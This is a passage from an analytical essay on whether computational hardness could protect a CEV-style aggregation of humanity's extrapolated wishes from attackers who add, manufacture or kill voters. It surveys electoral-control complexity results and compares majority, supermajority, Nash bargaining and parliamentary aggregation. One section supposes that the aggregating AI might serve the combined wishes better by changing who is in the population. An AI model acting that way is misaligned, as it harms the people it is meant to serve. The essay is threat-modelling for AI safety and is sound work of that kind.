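Rothe and Schend did not test adding or deleting voters to block a candidate, or under plurality to make one win, because fast exact algorithms already exist for those problems. Under plurality they tested attacks on the set of candidates and some ways of splitting up the voters. When the chair tried to make a candidate win by adding other candidates, the program ran out of time in 50% of the elections with random rankings and 34% of those with two mainstreams. At every election size, it found a successful attack in at most 20% of elections. The program did much worse on this problem than on some other hard problems.

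The averages for adding and deleting voters are high largely because of the small elections. Timeouts began once there were more than 32 voters, or at 16 voters when there were 128 candidates. If nearly all the timeouts came from elections with 64 or 128 voters, which made up a third of the total, the program failed on roughly a fifth to a half of those elections. With 32 voters and a limit of 10 deletions, there are about 108 million possible sets of voters to delete. With 128 voters and a limit of 42, there are more than 10³⁴, so the program could succeed only if it found a set that worked early in its search.

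It often did, because more voters made control more likely to succeed. This fits Xia's results on the number of voters an attacker needs. When every ranking is equally likely, the leader's margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters, while in these experiments the limit on how many voters the chair could add or delete grew in direct proportion to the number of voters. Two large camps can produce wider margins, which helps explain why control succeeded less often in the Two Mainstreams elections.

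Rothe and Schend's results also lacked a common sign of real difficulty. In many hard problems, the share of cases with a solution drops suddenly from nearly all to nearly none, and the hardest cases cluster around that drop. They found no such drop for any type of control they tested.

The experiments are suggestive at best for an extrapolation base. A third of humanity is about 2.8 billion people, far more than most attackers could add or remove, and the program could not search through sets of that size. But the program ran a simple search on a desktop computer and did not take advantage of voters having identical ballots, which would be the obvious way to handle a very large population.

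### A larger budget

The control problems are to decide whether an attack can succeed within a strict limit on the number of voters added or deleted. The problem may be much easier for an attacker who can exceed the minimum number needed. In the approval election built from the teacher's trios, the chair could add three voters from a pool of five, and only P, R and T worked. If he could add four, any four would work, because the outsider would then have four approvals and no pupil could have more than three.

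The same can happen in the larger version, with 60 pupils, 200 trios and 18 registered voters. If every pupil appears in ten trios, finding 20 suitable voters to add may be extremely hard, but adding any 29 is enough, because the outsider then gets 29 approvals and no pupil can have more than 28.

In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) write the chair's task under approval voting as an integer program with one condition for each rival the target candidate must overtake. If the chair adds voters, enough of them must approve the target but not that rival. If he deletes voters, enough of them must approve the rival but not the target. A known algorithm for such problems finds a successful attack whenever one exists, and the attack's size is at most a constant times ln *m* times that of the smallest successful attack, where *m* is the number of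 conditions. This also holds when voters have different weights.

If all voters have equal weight, a greedy method is enough to find an attack at most 1 + ln *r* times as large as necessary, where *r* is the number of rivals the target must overtake. At each step, the method picks the voter who helps against the most rivals still ahead of the target. The bound is about 5.6 times for a hundred rivals and 14.8 times for a million.

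Bui and colleagues also proved that no fast algorithm can do essentially better in every case unless P equals NP. Suppose nobody has voted yet, and each person in the pool approves the target and all but a few of its rivals. For the target to win alone, each rival must be rejected by at least one voter the chair adds. Achieving this with as few voters as possible is the set cover problem, which is already known to be hard to approximate any more closely.

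How much the logarithmic factor matters to an attacker depends on his method. If the smallest successful attack on a choice with a hundred leading rivals would kill 10,000 people, the greedy method might require up to 56,000 deaths. Someone recruiting willing newcomers might hardly notice the difference if the pool was large enough.

Bui and colleagues proved that, under Condorcet voting, finding any successful set of voters to add or delete is NP-hard, even if the chair has no limit on how many. Control is easier under approval voting because an added voter who approves the target never hurts it against any rival. But under Condorcet voting, a voter who helps the target against one rival may hurt it against another.

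A small case of their construction uses the same five trios. The candidates are the nine pupils, the target *w* and one more, *x*. Two registered voters rank all the pupils first, then *w*, then *x*. Two others rank *w* first, then *x*, then the pupils. Each pool voter ranks the three pupils in one trio first, then *x*, then *w*, then the other six pupils.

At the start, *w* beats *x* by four to none and ties with every pupil. Every newcomer prefers *x* to *w*, so after three additions *w* leads *x* by only four to three. Adding a fourth newcomer, which made the problem trivial under approval voting, would produce a tie here and make the attack fail. With three newcomers, *w* beats a pupil only if at most one newcomer ranks that pupil above *w*, so the chair must add exactly P, R and T.

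The result for deletion surprised Bui and colleagues, because a chair with no deletion limit could delete every voter. But an empty electorate has no Condorcet winner, and in their proof no voter ranks the target first. If even one voter did, the chair could make the target win by deleting everyone else, though this might be far more deletions than necessary.

Supporters also make it easier to control an election by adding voters. Suppose the target trails its strongest opponent by *D* votes head to head. Each new voter can improve that margin by only one, so the chair must add at least *D* + 1 voters, and *D* + 1 who rank the target first are enough. If the pool contains that many, he can find the smallest possible attack without difficult calculation. Likewise, a chair who deletes voters must remove at least *D* + 1, and removing *D* + 1 who rank the target last is enough. The hard cases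 arise when there are too few such voters and he must combine voters who each help the target in some contests and hurt it in others.

Approximation also helps an attacker who can choose the newcomers' rankings. Under Borda, finding the best rankings is NP-hard even for two newcomers, but Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a greedy method that never needs more than one newcomer above the minimum. Maximin offers a little more protection. Rothe and Schend report that the best known method may use up to five-thirds of the minimum, and that no fast method can guarantee less than one and a half times the minimum unless P equals NP. If 83 million newcomers were enough, an attacker using the best known method would need at most about 138 million.

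### What stays hard

Defenders of the complexity approach can reply that none of these shortcuts works in every case. Elections may have many alternatives, opinions may not lie along a line, searches may run out of time, and Condorcet voting has no general approximation. Rothe and Schend regard proofs that a problem is hard to approximate as further evidence that complexity can protect elections.

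Some problems also stay hard when the attack is small. With a pool of 1,000 voters, there are about 166 million ways to add three and more than 10²³ ways to add ten. Small attacks would be easier to compute with an algorithm whose running time grows explosively only with the number of additions, *k*, and not with the size of the pool. If it took 2*ᵏ* steps for each person in the pool, choosing ten voters to add would take about a million steps. A problem with this kind of algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

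Erdélyi and Fellows (2010), in *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting*, gave strong evidence that no such algorithm exists for making a candidate win under fallback voting, whether the chair adds or deletes voters. They showed that such an algorithm would also solve the problem of placing *k* fire stations so that every town has one or borders a town that does. Specialists do not expect to find an algorithm of this kind for that problem.

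Yang found similar hardness in two procedures that parliaments use, both of which take the alternatives in a fixed order. Under the amendment procedure, each new alternative faces the winner so far in a majority vote. Under the successive procedure, the winner is the first alternative that a majority prefers to all the later ones. In both procedures, if the target comes last, it is hard to choose which voters to delete to make it win, even when the chair will delete only a few voters or leave only a few. Under the successive procedure, the difficulty depends on the order, because a fixed-parameter algorithm exists when few alternatives come before the target.

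These results limit what a single general algorithm can achieve, but they are also worst-case results, as Rothe and Schend note of the parameterized ones. They protect an election only if its actual electorate is one of the hard cases. An attacking chair can try every shortcut and needs only one to work. If he knows the votes, he can also try unreliable methods at no risk, because he can count the altered election in advance and discard any plan that fails.

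Cryptographers face a similar problem, but they can generate keys at random in a way that they believe makes nearly every key hard to break. Election designers have no equivalent remedy. The designers of an extrapolation base could choose a rule that is computationally hard to exploit in the worst case, but they could not choose humanity's preferences to make it hard to exploit in practice.

Blocking an alternative is easy under most of these rules, so hardness is most useful against someone who wants an outcome that few people rank first, must work with people who already exist, and can add or remove only slightly more of them than the minimum needed. Even then, the problem might be easy to solve for that particular election.

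## Would computational hardness stop a superintelligent manipulator?

The best reason to think computational hardness would stop a superintelligent manipulator is that NP-hardness limits algorithms, and a mind that runs on a computer is an algorithm. A superintelligence might find better methods than any human has, but if P and NP differ, none of them will solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

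Better methods would still help. At a billion tries a second, a computer would take about 50 billion years to try every way of choosing 20 trios from 200. A cleverer program keeps a table of all the groups of pupils that the teacher could split exactly into willing trios, and works up from small groups to the whole class. With 60 pupils there are 2⁶⁰ possible groups, so at a billion entries a second the table takes about 37 years. A machine a million times faster would need about 20 minutes. But each extra pupil doubles the table, and for a class of 120 the faster machine would need about 40 trillion years. The work grows in the same way with the number of rivals when an attacker chooses which voters to add under approval voting, and 120 rivals is not many if the alternatives are complete plans for the future.

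Quantum computers do not seem to remove the limit. Blanc, Docter and colleagues note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) that NP-complete problems appear to resist efficient quantum algorithms despite decades of effort. The best general quantum search method, Grover's algorithm, searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. That is far fewer steps than checking each possibility, but the number still grows exponentially when *N* does.

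This argument doesn't rule out a successful attack. The attacker's particular election may be small or easy to solve, and he may have heuristics that usually work or enough hardware to solve his case. He may also be able to add or delete more voters than the minimum needed. The argument also depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved.

### P and NP in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions close to P against NP, with mixed implications for it.

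In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time, whose exponent grows roughly as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), slightly more slowly than *n*.

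An attacker would gain nothing from running the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use, which learn a new condition from each dead end.

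The refutation weakens part of the case for hardness. The exponential time hypothesis implied that finding *k* mutually connected points in a network cannot be much faster than trying every group of *k*. Results like that were one reason to expect no fixed-parameter algorithm for problems such as placing *k* fire stations, on which the parameterized results about fallback voting depend. The refutation removes that reason, but it doesn't supply such an algorithm.

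A result on the other side came a month later, on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that dates from the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. The permanent takes one entry from each row and column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, so here it is *ad* − *bc*. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that no comparable shortcut built from additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))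 operations for some constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

P versus NP is still open. The proof does not rule out a fast program that uses other operations, because ordinary computers manipulate individual bits, and a calculation limited to additions and multiplications may be much weaker. Fortnow thinks a solution is still "far out of reach for man or machine". Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says he has no idea whether one will come within a week or a year. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, and he raised it to 96% after the November proofs.

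Some problems are now also known to be hard to approximate. On 6 October, OpenAI released several results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture makes it NP-hard, for many optimisation problems, to find even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give. It doesn't weaken the guarantees already proven for greedy methods, including those for approval voting. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of that month's first batch of results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

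Proving P ≠ NP would confirm the defender's assumption, but it would still guarantee hardness only in the worst case. A proof of P = NP might yield an algorithm as useless in practice as the new one for 3-SAT. Whether P equals NP therefore matters less to someone defending an extrapolation base than whether the particular election he has to defend is computationally hard to control.

### A hard problem and a hard election

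Evidence that one particular problem is hard is usually weaker than evidence that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares NP-complete problems with 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. Researchers widely believed that no method was substantially faster, mainly because many of them had looked for one and failed. People have also failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, but there is a second argument that those problems are hard, since a fast algorithm for any one of them would solve every problem in NP quickly. A faster algorithm for 3SUM would speed up only 15 or 20 equivalent problems.

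Modern cryptography depends on the weaker kind of evidence. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the point nearest to a given position seems to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Some new encryption standards rely on such problems because quantum computers can break the older systems. Blanc and colleagues list both lattice problems and NP-complete problems as apparently resistant to efficient quantum algorithms. But the lattice problems that cryptographers use are not known to be as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for them could break the encryption without settling whether P equals NP.

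Someone attacking an extrapolation base would face one particular election, and no theorem about NP proves that this election is hard to manipulate. We might believe it is hard, as cryptographers believe lattice problems are hard, but we would have less reason to. Cryptographers spent decades attacking lattice problems before relying on them, and nobody could practice attacking humanity's extrapolated wishes before knowing what those wishes are.

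### Making voters instead of choosing them

An attacker who can create voters avoids most of these questions. The proofs that adding voters is hard assume a fixed pool of voters with inconvenient preferences. In the approval election built from the teacher's trios, everyone in the pool who approves the outsider, *w*, also approves three of its rivals. With nine pupils, each pupil starts with one approval and *w* with none, and the chair has to find the right three voters to add, P, R and T. An attacker who could create voters would add two who approve only *w*, and *w* would win by two approvals to one.

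The larger election is no harder for him. Each of the 60 pupils starts with 18 approvals, so 19 newcomers who approve only *w* are enough. In general, if the target has *a* approvals and its strongest rival has *b*, he needs *b* − *a* + 1 such newcomers, which he can calculate without searching for an exact cover.

Condorcet voting is just as easy to control with a manufactured voter. In the election that Bui and colleagues' proof produces from the same five trios, *w* ties with every pupil and comfortably beats the remaining candidate. The chair again has to find P, R and T, because everyone in the pool ranks some pupils above *w*. But one manufactured voter who ranks *w* first would break all nine ties.

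This is consistent with the hardness proofs, which show only that a resistant rule is hard to control for some combinations of electorate and pool. An attacker who can manufacture voters has a very convenient pool, with as many copies of every possible ballot as the attacker can produce. Control by adding voters from such a pool is coalitional manipulation, which is trivial under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting because every added voter should cast the same ballot.

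Some attackers might be able to create only a few voters and have to find the rest among existing people. In *Control in the presence of manipulators*, Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2020) study pools that mix ordinary voters with blank ones whose ballots the chair fills in. The mixed problem is at least as hard as ordinary control, since the number of blank voters may be zero. But even a few blank voters can make a particular case much easier.

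Suppose the attacker on the 60-pupil election may add 20 voters and can manufacture 12 of them. He gives all 12 a ballot for *w* alone, then needs eight voters from the pool whose trios do not overlap. With those eight, *w* has 20 approvals and no pupil has more than 19. To find them, he can pick any trio, cross out those that overlap it, and repeat. If every pupil appears in ten trios, each trio overlaps at most 27 others. Each pick therefore removes at most 28 trios, including itself, so after seven picks at least four of the 200 remain for the eighth. A person could do this by hand, whereas finding 20 non-overlapping trios might be extremely hard.

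### Borda and other awkward rules

Under Borda, newcomers have no single best ballot, because they must also give points to the target's rivals and spread them so that no rival overtakes the target. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011), and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (2011), independently proved that finding such a spread is NP-hard even for two newcomers. Betzler and colleagues' proof uses only three existing voters, so the difficulty comes from the number of alternatives, not the size of the electorate.

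In the elections used in both proofs, each leading rival can receive only a limited number of further points before it passes the target, and these limits add up to exactly the number of points that the two newcomers must give those rivals. The newcomers' rankings therefore have to give each rival exactly its limit. Betzler and colleagues think a realistic election is unlikely to be this tight for a large number of candidates.

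One more newcomer creates slack because, with *m* alternatives, each newcomer gives the target *m* − 1 points and its rivals an average of (*m* − 2)/2, less than half as many. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, proved the guarantee mentioned earlier, that a greedy method needs at most one newcomer above the minimum. Under this method, each newcomer ranks the target first and the rivals in reverse order of their current scores, so the strongest rival comes last.

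Davies and colleagues give an example with four alternatives, in which the attacker wants D. The two existing voters rank them C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D. The greedy method adds three newcomers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing voters | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| After a newcomer ranks D, A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| After another ranks D, A, B, C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| After a third ranks D, C, B, A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

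Two newcomers could have produced a four-way tie on six points by ranking the alternatives D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B. The greedy method therefore used one voter too many if a shared win is enough. It used the fewest possible if D has to win alone, because two newcomers can't achieve that. They can raise D to at most six points, which leaves at least 18 among A, B and C, so at least one of those three has six or more.

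The proof that the greedy method works so well relies on the group of strongest rivals, which the newcomers always rank in the bottom places. No other rankings could give that group fewer points in total, so any successful attack has to raise the target above the group's average. The greedy method also keeps the scores within the group close together, so the highest is near enough to the average that one extra newcomer lifts the target past it. Adding that newcomer would take almost no extra effort for an attacker who is making minds by the billion.

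Other rules make it harder to work out how manufactured voters should vote. Under the single transferable vote, designing even one added voter's ranking is NP-hard. But an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first always wins under this rule, so an attacker who can add more voters than there are humans can avoid the hard problem by having them all rank its preferred alternative first.

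Under Copeland, an attacker can spoil their candidate's win by adding one voter too many. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an election with six voters in which A beats B and C by four votes to two but loses to D by the same margin. B and C both beat D and tie with each other. A wins with two victories. A seventh voter, whatever their ranking, cannot reverse any of the four-to-two results but must break the tie between B and C, which gives one of them a second victory and a share of first place with A. The attacker can restore A's outright win by adding an eighth voter whose ranking reverses the seventh's.

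Under veto voting, an attack that manufactures voters is easy to plan but can require a huge number of them. Each voter rejects one alternative, and the one with the fewest rejections wins. If all *n* existing people reject the target, each of its *m* − 1 rivals must collect *n* + 1 rejections, and each newcomer can supply only one. The attacker then needs (*n* + 1)(*m* − 1) newcomers. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that this many is always enough under any rule that awards points by position, unless the rule gives every position the same points. For 8.3 billion people and ten alternatives, that is about 75 billion newcomers. With 1,000 alternatives, it is about 8.3 trillion.

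### Killing still means choosing

Deleting voters remains computationally hard because an attacker cannot choose the preferences of people who already exist. Under approval or Condorcet voting, finding the fewest people to kill to make an outcome win is still an NP-hard problem. If the attacker could instead rewrite people's extrapolated wishes, that would be bribery in the technical sense, not voter deletion.

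Even this protection is narrow. Blocking an outcome by deletion is easy to plan under both rules, and an attacker who can create voters as well as kill them does not need to solve the hard problem. The combined attack still counts as hard because it includes cases in which he cannot add anyone. An attacker who can add billions of voters can leave the existing population alone, and killing would be both harder to plan and more conspicuous.

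### Predicting what people would want

A lack of knowledge could hold an attacker back for longer than computational hardness. The chair in a control problem knows every vote, but someone attacking CEV would have to predict what billions of people would want if they knew more and thought faster. CEV needs a superintelligence to make that same prediction.

In *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* (2016), Reger considers a chair who knows only part of some ballots and wants an attack that succeeds whatever the missing parts contain. He examines nine kinds of partial knowledge. For example, the chair might know a voter's favourites but not the rest of the ranking, or know some voters' ballots completely and others' not at all. The rules he studies require every voter to approve, or to reject, exactly *k* candidates.

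When the chair adds voters, uncertainty about how the people already registered will vote never turns an easy problem into a hard one under these rules. The chair counts only the target's certain approvals, gives each rival every approval it might have, and treats those totals as real. He may need to add more voters as a result. Suppose 100 people vote by plurality, and the chair knows of 40 votes for A, 35 for B and 15 for C but cannot predict the other ten. To guarantee that B wins alone, he must allow for all ten choosing A, so he needs 16 new B voters. If he knew that the ten favoured C, he would need only six. By the same reasoning, an attacker who could not predict a tenth of humanity might have to create as many as 830 million extra voters to be certain of winning. He could create fewer if he accepted some risk of losing.

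Ignorance about the pool can make the calculation harder. If every voter approves exactly two candidates, choosing whom to add is easy with full information but NP-complete under some of Reger's kinds of partial knowledge. For example, the chair may know that a pool voter approves the target and one of three pupils, but not which pupil. To be certain of the result, he has to count that voter against all three, which brings back the problem of the trios. Under plurality, control stays easy in every case, because he can add people who certainly support the target.

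A manufacturer suffers less from this kind of ignorance because he chooses what goes into the pool. He still has to know what his creations would want after extrapolation, unless he copies himself and is content with whatever he would want on reflection, since his copies will want much the same. If the copies outnumber everyone else, he also does not have to predict other people's wishes, at least under a rule that gives a majority its first choice.

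Copying does concentrate the risk. If an attacker recruits a million different people and misjudges some of them, the errors may partly cancel out. But if he makes a trillion copies of one mind after misjudging how extrapolation would change it, nearly all of them will differ from his prediction in the same way. He might reduce the risk by extrapolating a single copy himself before making the rest. That would require some of the extrapolation ability he hopes to exploit, though far less than extrapolating all of humanity.

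### Voters who arrive one at a time

The base also changes while the attacker is working, as people are born and die. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (2012), study a chair who meets voters one at a time and must decide about each immediately. In one example, a candidate going door to door can persuade only a limited number of people to register. At each door she considers whether she can still guarantee victory, whatever the people she has not yet met want.

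For some specially constructed voting rules, this question is PSPACE-complete even with only two candidates. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. Its hardest problems resemble deciding whether a player can force a win in a long game, because each decision must allow for every possible reply. Under plurality, the question is again easy. The candidate registers her supporters until her charisma runs out, then tests whether victory is certain by assuming that the remaining voters will all back her strongest rival if they can.

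An attacker who can wait until just before the count avoids the sequence. Dr. Evil knew that the AI would run in a week, so he could have released all his copies on the last day. Keeping the date of the count secret would force such an attacker to act early and maintain his lead, and the expense would depend on the price of storing his copies.

Acting early would also give other people time to respond. Fitzsimmons and colleagues analyse contests between a chair and a group of voters who choose their ballots to defeat him. Under some artificial voting rules, planning an addition of voters that will survive every response is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting, each type of control that is computationally easy without opponents remains easy with them. A chair who deletes voters before his opponents vote does best to delete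 those opponents first. If several groups could manufacture minds, the calculation would matter less than which group could make the most minds before the count.

### The best-informed chair

The AI that combines the volitions would face none of these problems, because it would know everyone's extrapolated wishes, the aggregation rule and the date of the count. It could also test the effect of adding or removing anyone by rerunning the count. It would have no reason to rig the count if it intended to ignore the result. But an AI that aimed to satisfy the combined wishes as fully as possible might satisfy them more fully with a different population, such as one whose members disagreed less.

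Other people could use its knowledge too. Engineers would presumably want to see what the system would do before letting it act, and each test run would give anyone who saw the output a forecast of the vote. In Wei Dai's story, the AI is already in its last tests when Dr. Evil starts copying himself. He might have learned from a leaked result how many copies he needed, or that the AI was going to do what he wanted anyway.

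## How do methods for combining extrapolated volitions respond to added or removed people?

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to count the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so it is not a majority vote. But he gave no formula for combining the wishes, so the AI's builders would have to choose one. The obvious candidates respond very differently to the same attack.

Suppose all 100 members of an extrapolation base want the AI to carry out the same plan. An attacker adds *m* identical members who want a different plan, and each side considers the other's plan worthless. Assume for now that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly and that the newcomers still want their plan after extrapolation.

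### Counting heads and adding up utilities

Under majority choice, the AI carries out whatever more than half the members prefer. If all 100 members of a base oppose the attacker's plan, the attacker must add 101 supporters, because 100 would only produce a tie. A divided base is much easier to attack. If 51 members favour one plan and 49 another, removing three of the 51 leaves 48 against 49 and reverses the result.

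CEV would not begin with a bill of rights to limit such a majority. Yudkowsky argued that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from the people who believe in them, so if most people did not share that belief, the majority might win. He also expected that if he wrote a list of ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. That is a reasonable argument for trusting humanity over a programmer, but it is less persuasive if an attacker can create the majority.

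A second method adds up utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values each outcome. People's raw numbers have no common scale, so the AI first normalises them, giving each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. It then chooses the outcome *x* with the highest total:

Σᵢ (*uᵢ*(*x*) − min *uᵢ*) / (max *uᵢ* − min *uᵢ*)

With only two plans, everyone gives one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, so the attacker again needs 101 newcomers. Without normalisation, he might need only one newcomer, if he could make a mind that wanted its plan more than 100 times as intensely as an ordinary person wants anything.

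Normalisation has its own weakness when one of the possible outcomes is terrible. Suppose the AI could also create a hell that the 100 original members consider 100 times as bad as their own plan is good, compared with getting nothing. On their normalised scales, hell is 0, their own plan is 1 and getting nothing is 100/101, or about 0.99. The attacker's plan leaves them with nothing, so each of them gives it 0.99. If one newcomer gives the attacker's plan 1 and everything else 0, the original plan scores 100 and the attacker's plan wins with 99.01 + 1, or 100.01. This happens even if nobody wants the hell, because including it compresses the original members' other preferences into the top hundredth of the scale. Without it, the attacker would again need 101 newcomers, so whoever chooses the outcomes that set the scale has a great deal of power.

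Yudkowsky's weighting by strength and clarity also favours manufactured members. Ordinary people have conflicting wishes about most things, but an attacker who designs minds could leave the conflicts out. Yudkowsky suggested that 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference can balance 60% with a weak, self-contradictory one, which means each person in the smaller group counts about six times as much. At that rate, 17 manufactured people with a strong, clear preference would outweigh 100 people with weak, self-contradictory ones.

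### Acting only when nearly everyone agrees

CEV's emphasis on coherence suggests a more cautious rule. Suppose the AI carries out a plan only if at least 90% of members support it, and otherwise leaves things alone. Supporters must then outnumber objectors by at least nine to one.

With 100 original members and a 90% threshold, 12 newcomers are enough to block the original members' plan. Eleven are too few because the original members would still outnumber them by more than nine to one. To impose their own plan, the newcomers would have to outnumber the original members nine to one, which takes 900 of them. A stricter threshold widens the gap. At 99%, two newcomers can block the plan, but imposing one takes 9,900.

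Because one objector cancels nine supporters, an attacker who wants to stop the AI from carrying out a plan would rather add people, and one who wants the plan to pass would rather remove them. If a plan has 95 supporters and five objectors, an attacker can block it by adding six objectors or killing 51 supporters. A plan with 80 supporters and 20 objectors falls short of the 90% threshold, and an attacker can get it passed by adding 100 supporters or killing 12 objectors. In the base divided 51 to 49, killing three people changes nothing, because neither side is near 90%.

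Blocking is a safe failure only if inaction is safe. If the original plan is to stop a plague, 12 newcomers who like plagues could prevent the AI from acting. Yudkowsky tried to allow for this by requiring less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to cause one. If 60% support were enough to prevent a disaster, an attacker would need 67 newcomers to block the AI. The attacker might also halt the whole project by adding enough members with unpredictable, contradictory wishes, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to pause or shut down if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

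These rules might not last. Yudkowsky decided later in his 2004 paper that they belonged in a world people might choose to live in, not necessarily in the AI's starting procedure. He worried that if every change required a compromise, humanity could never escape the programmers' first design, so he wanted any side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. He conceded that 80% of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. In the example, 400 newcomers would make the original members that 20%. An attacker who won once could make that win permanent by removing everyone else from the base.

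### Sharing the outcome

Arbital gives the example of a helpful person who can bring only one juice to two people who want different ones. If there is no juice they both like, he might flip a coin to decide whose preference to follow, then bring a juice that person likes and the other doesn't mind. The equivalent for a large group is a random ballot, in which each member names a favourite outcome and the AI follows one ballot drawn at random. Of the 100 + *m* equally likely ballots, *m* belong to the newcomers, so the attacker's chance of winning is *m*/(100 + *m*).

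Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, gives the attacker the same fraction as a share instead of a chance. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if there is no deal.

Suppose the members are dividing a resource such as land or energy, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The newcomers' project receives a fraction *y* of the resource and the original members' project receives the rest. If utilities are linear, so that twice as much of the resource is twice as good, each newcomer gains *y* and each original member gains 1 − *y*. The AI therefore maximises

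*yᵐ*(1 − *y*)¹⁰⁰

Taking logarithms gives *m* ln *y* + 100 ln(1 − *y*). This is greatest where its slope, *m*/*y* − 100/(1 − *y*), is zero. Then *m*(1 − *y*) = 100*y*, so *y* = *m*/(100 + *m*). The answer is the same if members want separate shares for themselves, because the product of their shares is greatest when all the shares are equal.

| Newcomers | Majority choice | 90% rule | Random ballot (chance) or Nash bargaining (share) |
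|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original plan | Original plan | 1.0% to the newcomer |
| 12 | Original plan | No action | 10.7% to the newcomers |
| 101 | Newcomers' plan | No action | 50.2% to the newcomers |
| 900 | Newcomers' plan | Newcomers' plan | 90.0% to the newcomers |

Under a random ballot or Nash bargaining, an attacker does not have to reach a threshold. Each added person increases the attacker's chance or share, though by less than the one before. Deletions also have a gradual effect. Killing three of the 51 members on one side of the divided base reduces that side's chance or share from 51% to 48/97, or 49.5%.

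An attacker therefore always has a reason to add one more person, but he can never take everything, and the share he leaves could still be valuable if the resource is large. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would leave 8 billion people with about 0.8% of the total, which for the stars in the Milky Way is at least 800 million stars. Under majority choice, the 8 billion would get nothing. A random ballot is much riskier for them than Nash bargaining, since it would give them a 0.8% chance of everything and otherwise nothing.

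Nash bargaining also favours people who are hard to satisfy. Suppose the original members have diminishing returns, so that their utility is the square root of their share, while the newcomers' utility is linear. The square root lowers the exponent on the original members' side from 100 to 50, and the newcomers' share rises to *m*/(50 + *m*). A hundred newcomers would then get two-thirds of the resource instead of half. Because of diminishing returns, the original members lose proportionally less utility than resources. But an attacker who designs minds still has a reason to make them insatiable.

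### Bostrom's parliament

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliamentary model for how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Arbital applies the idea to CEV, with delegates who represent extrapolated people. A group that cares intensely about one issue can use most of its limited influence on that issue, and Yudkowsky expected that a small minority could protect animals this way.

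Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, explains that the delegates must negotiate as if the AI were going to settle the vote by lottery, with a proposal that got 1% of the votes having a 1% chance of winning. In fact, the proposal with the most votes wins. This rule protects minorities, because without it any majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

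The pretence makes no difference in the simple example, where the two plans have nothing in common. Each delegate votes for their own plan, and the attacker needs 101 newcomers to win. If the members are dividing a resource, their delegates can make deals, and each side negotiates as if failing to agree would give the newcomers' plan a chance of *m*/(100 + *m*). The baseline for negotiation is therefore a random ballot, which Yudkowsky calls a random dictator.

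Cederborg objects that this baseline rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that an AI ought to punish all heretics as severely as possible. Their delegates would give up their small imaginary chance of the worst punishment in exchange for a lesser one. Nearly everyone else is a heretic, and the heretics' delegates must treat that chance as real. If the worst punishment is bad enough, they do best to vote for the lesser one, which can itself be horrific as long as the AI can think of something far worse. The fanatics could never have won the actual vote by themselves, but they get billions of people to vote for their own punishment.

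Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, and gave a simpler version. Suppose a fraction *s* of the members would create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. The other members would create heaven. For them, the expected value of a random dictator is

(1 − *s*) − 100*s* = 1 − 101*s*

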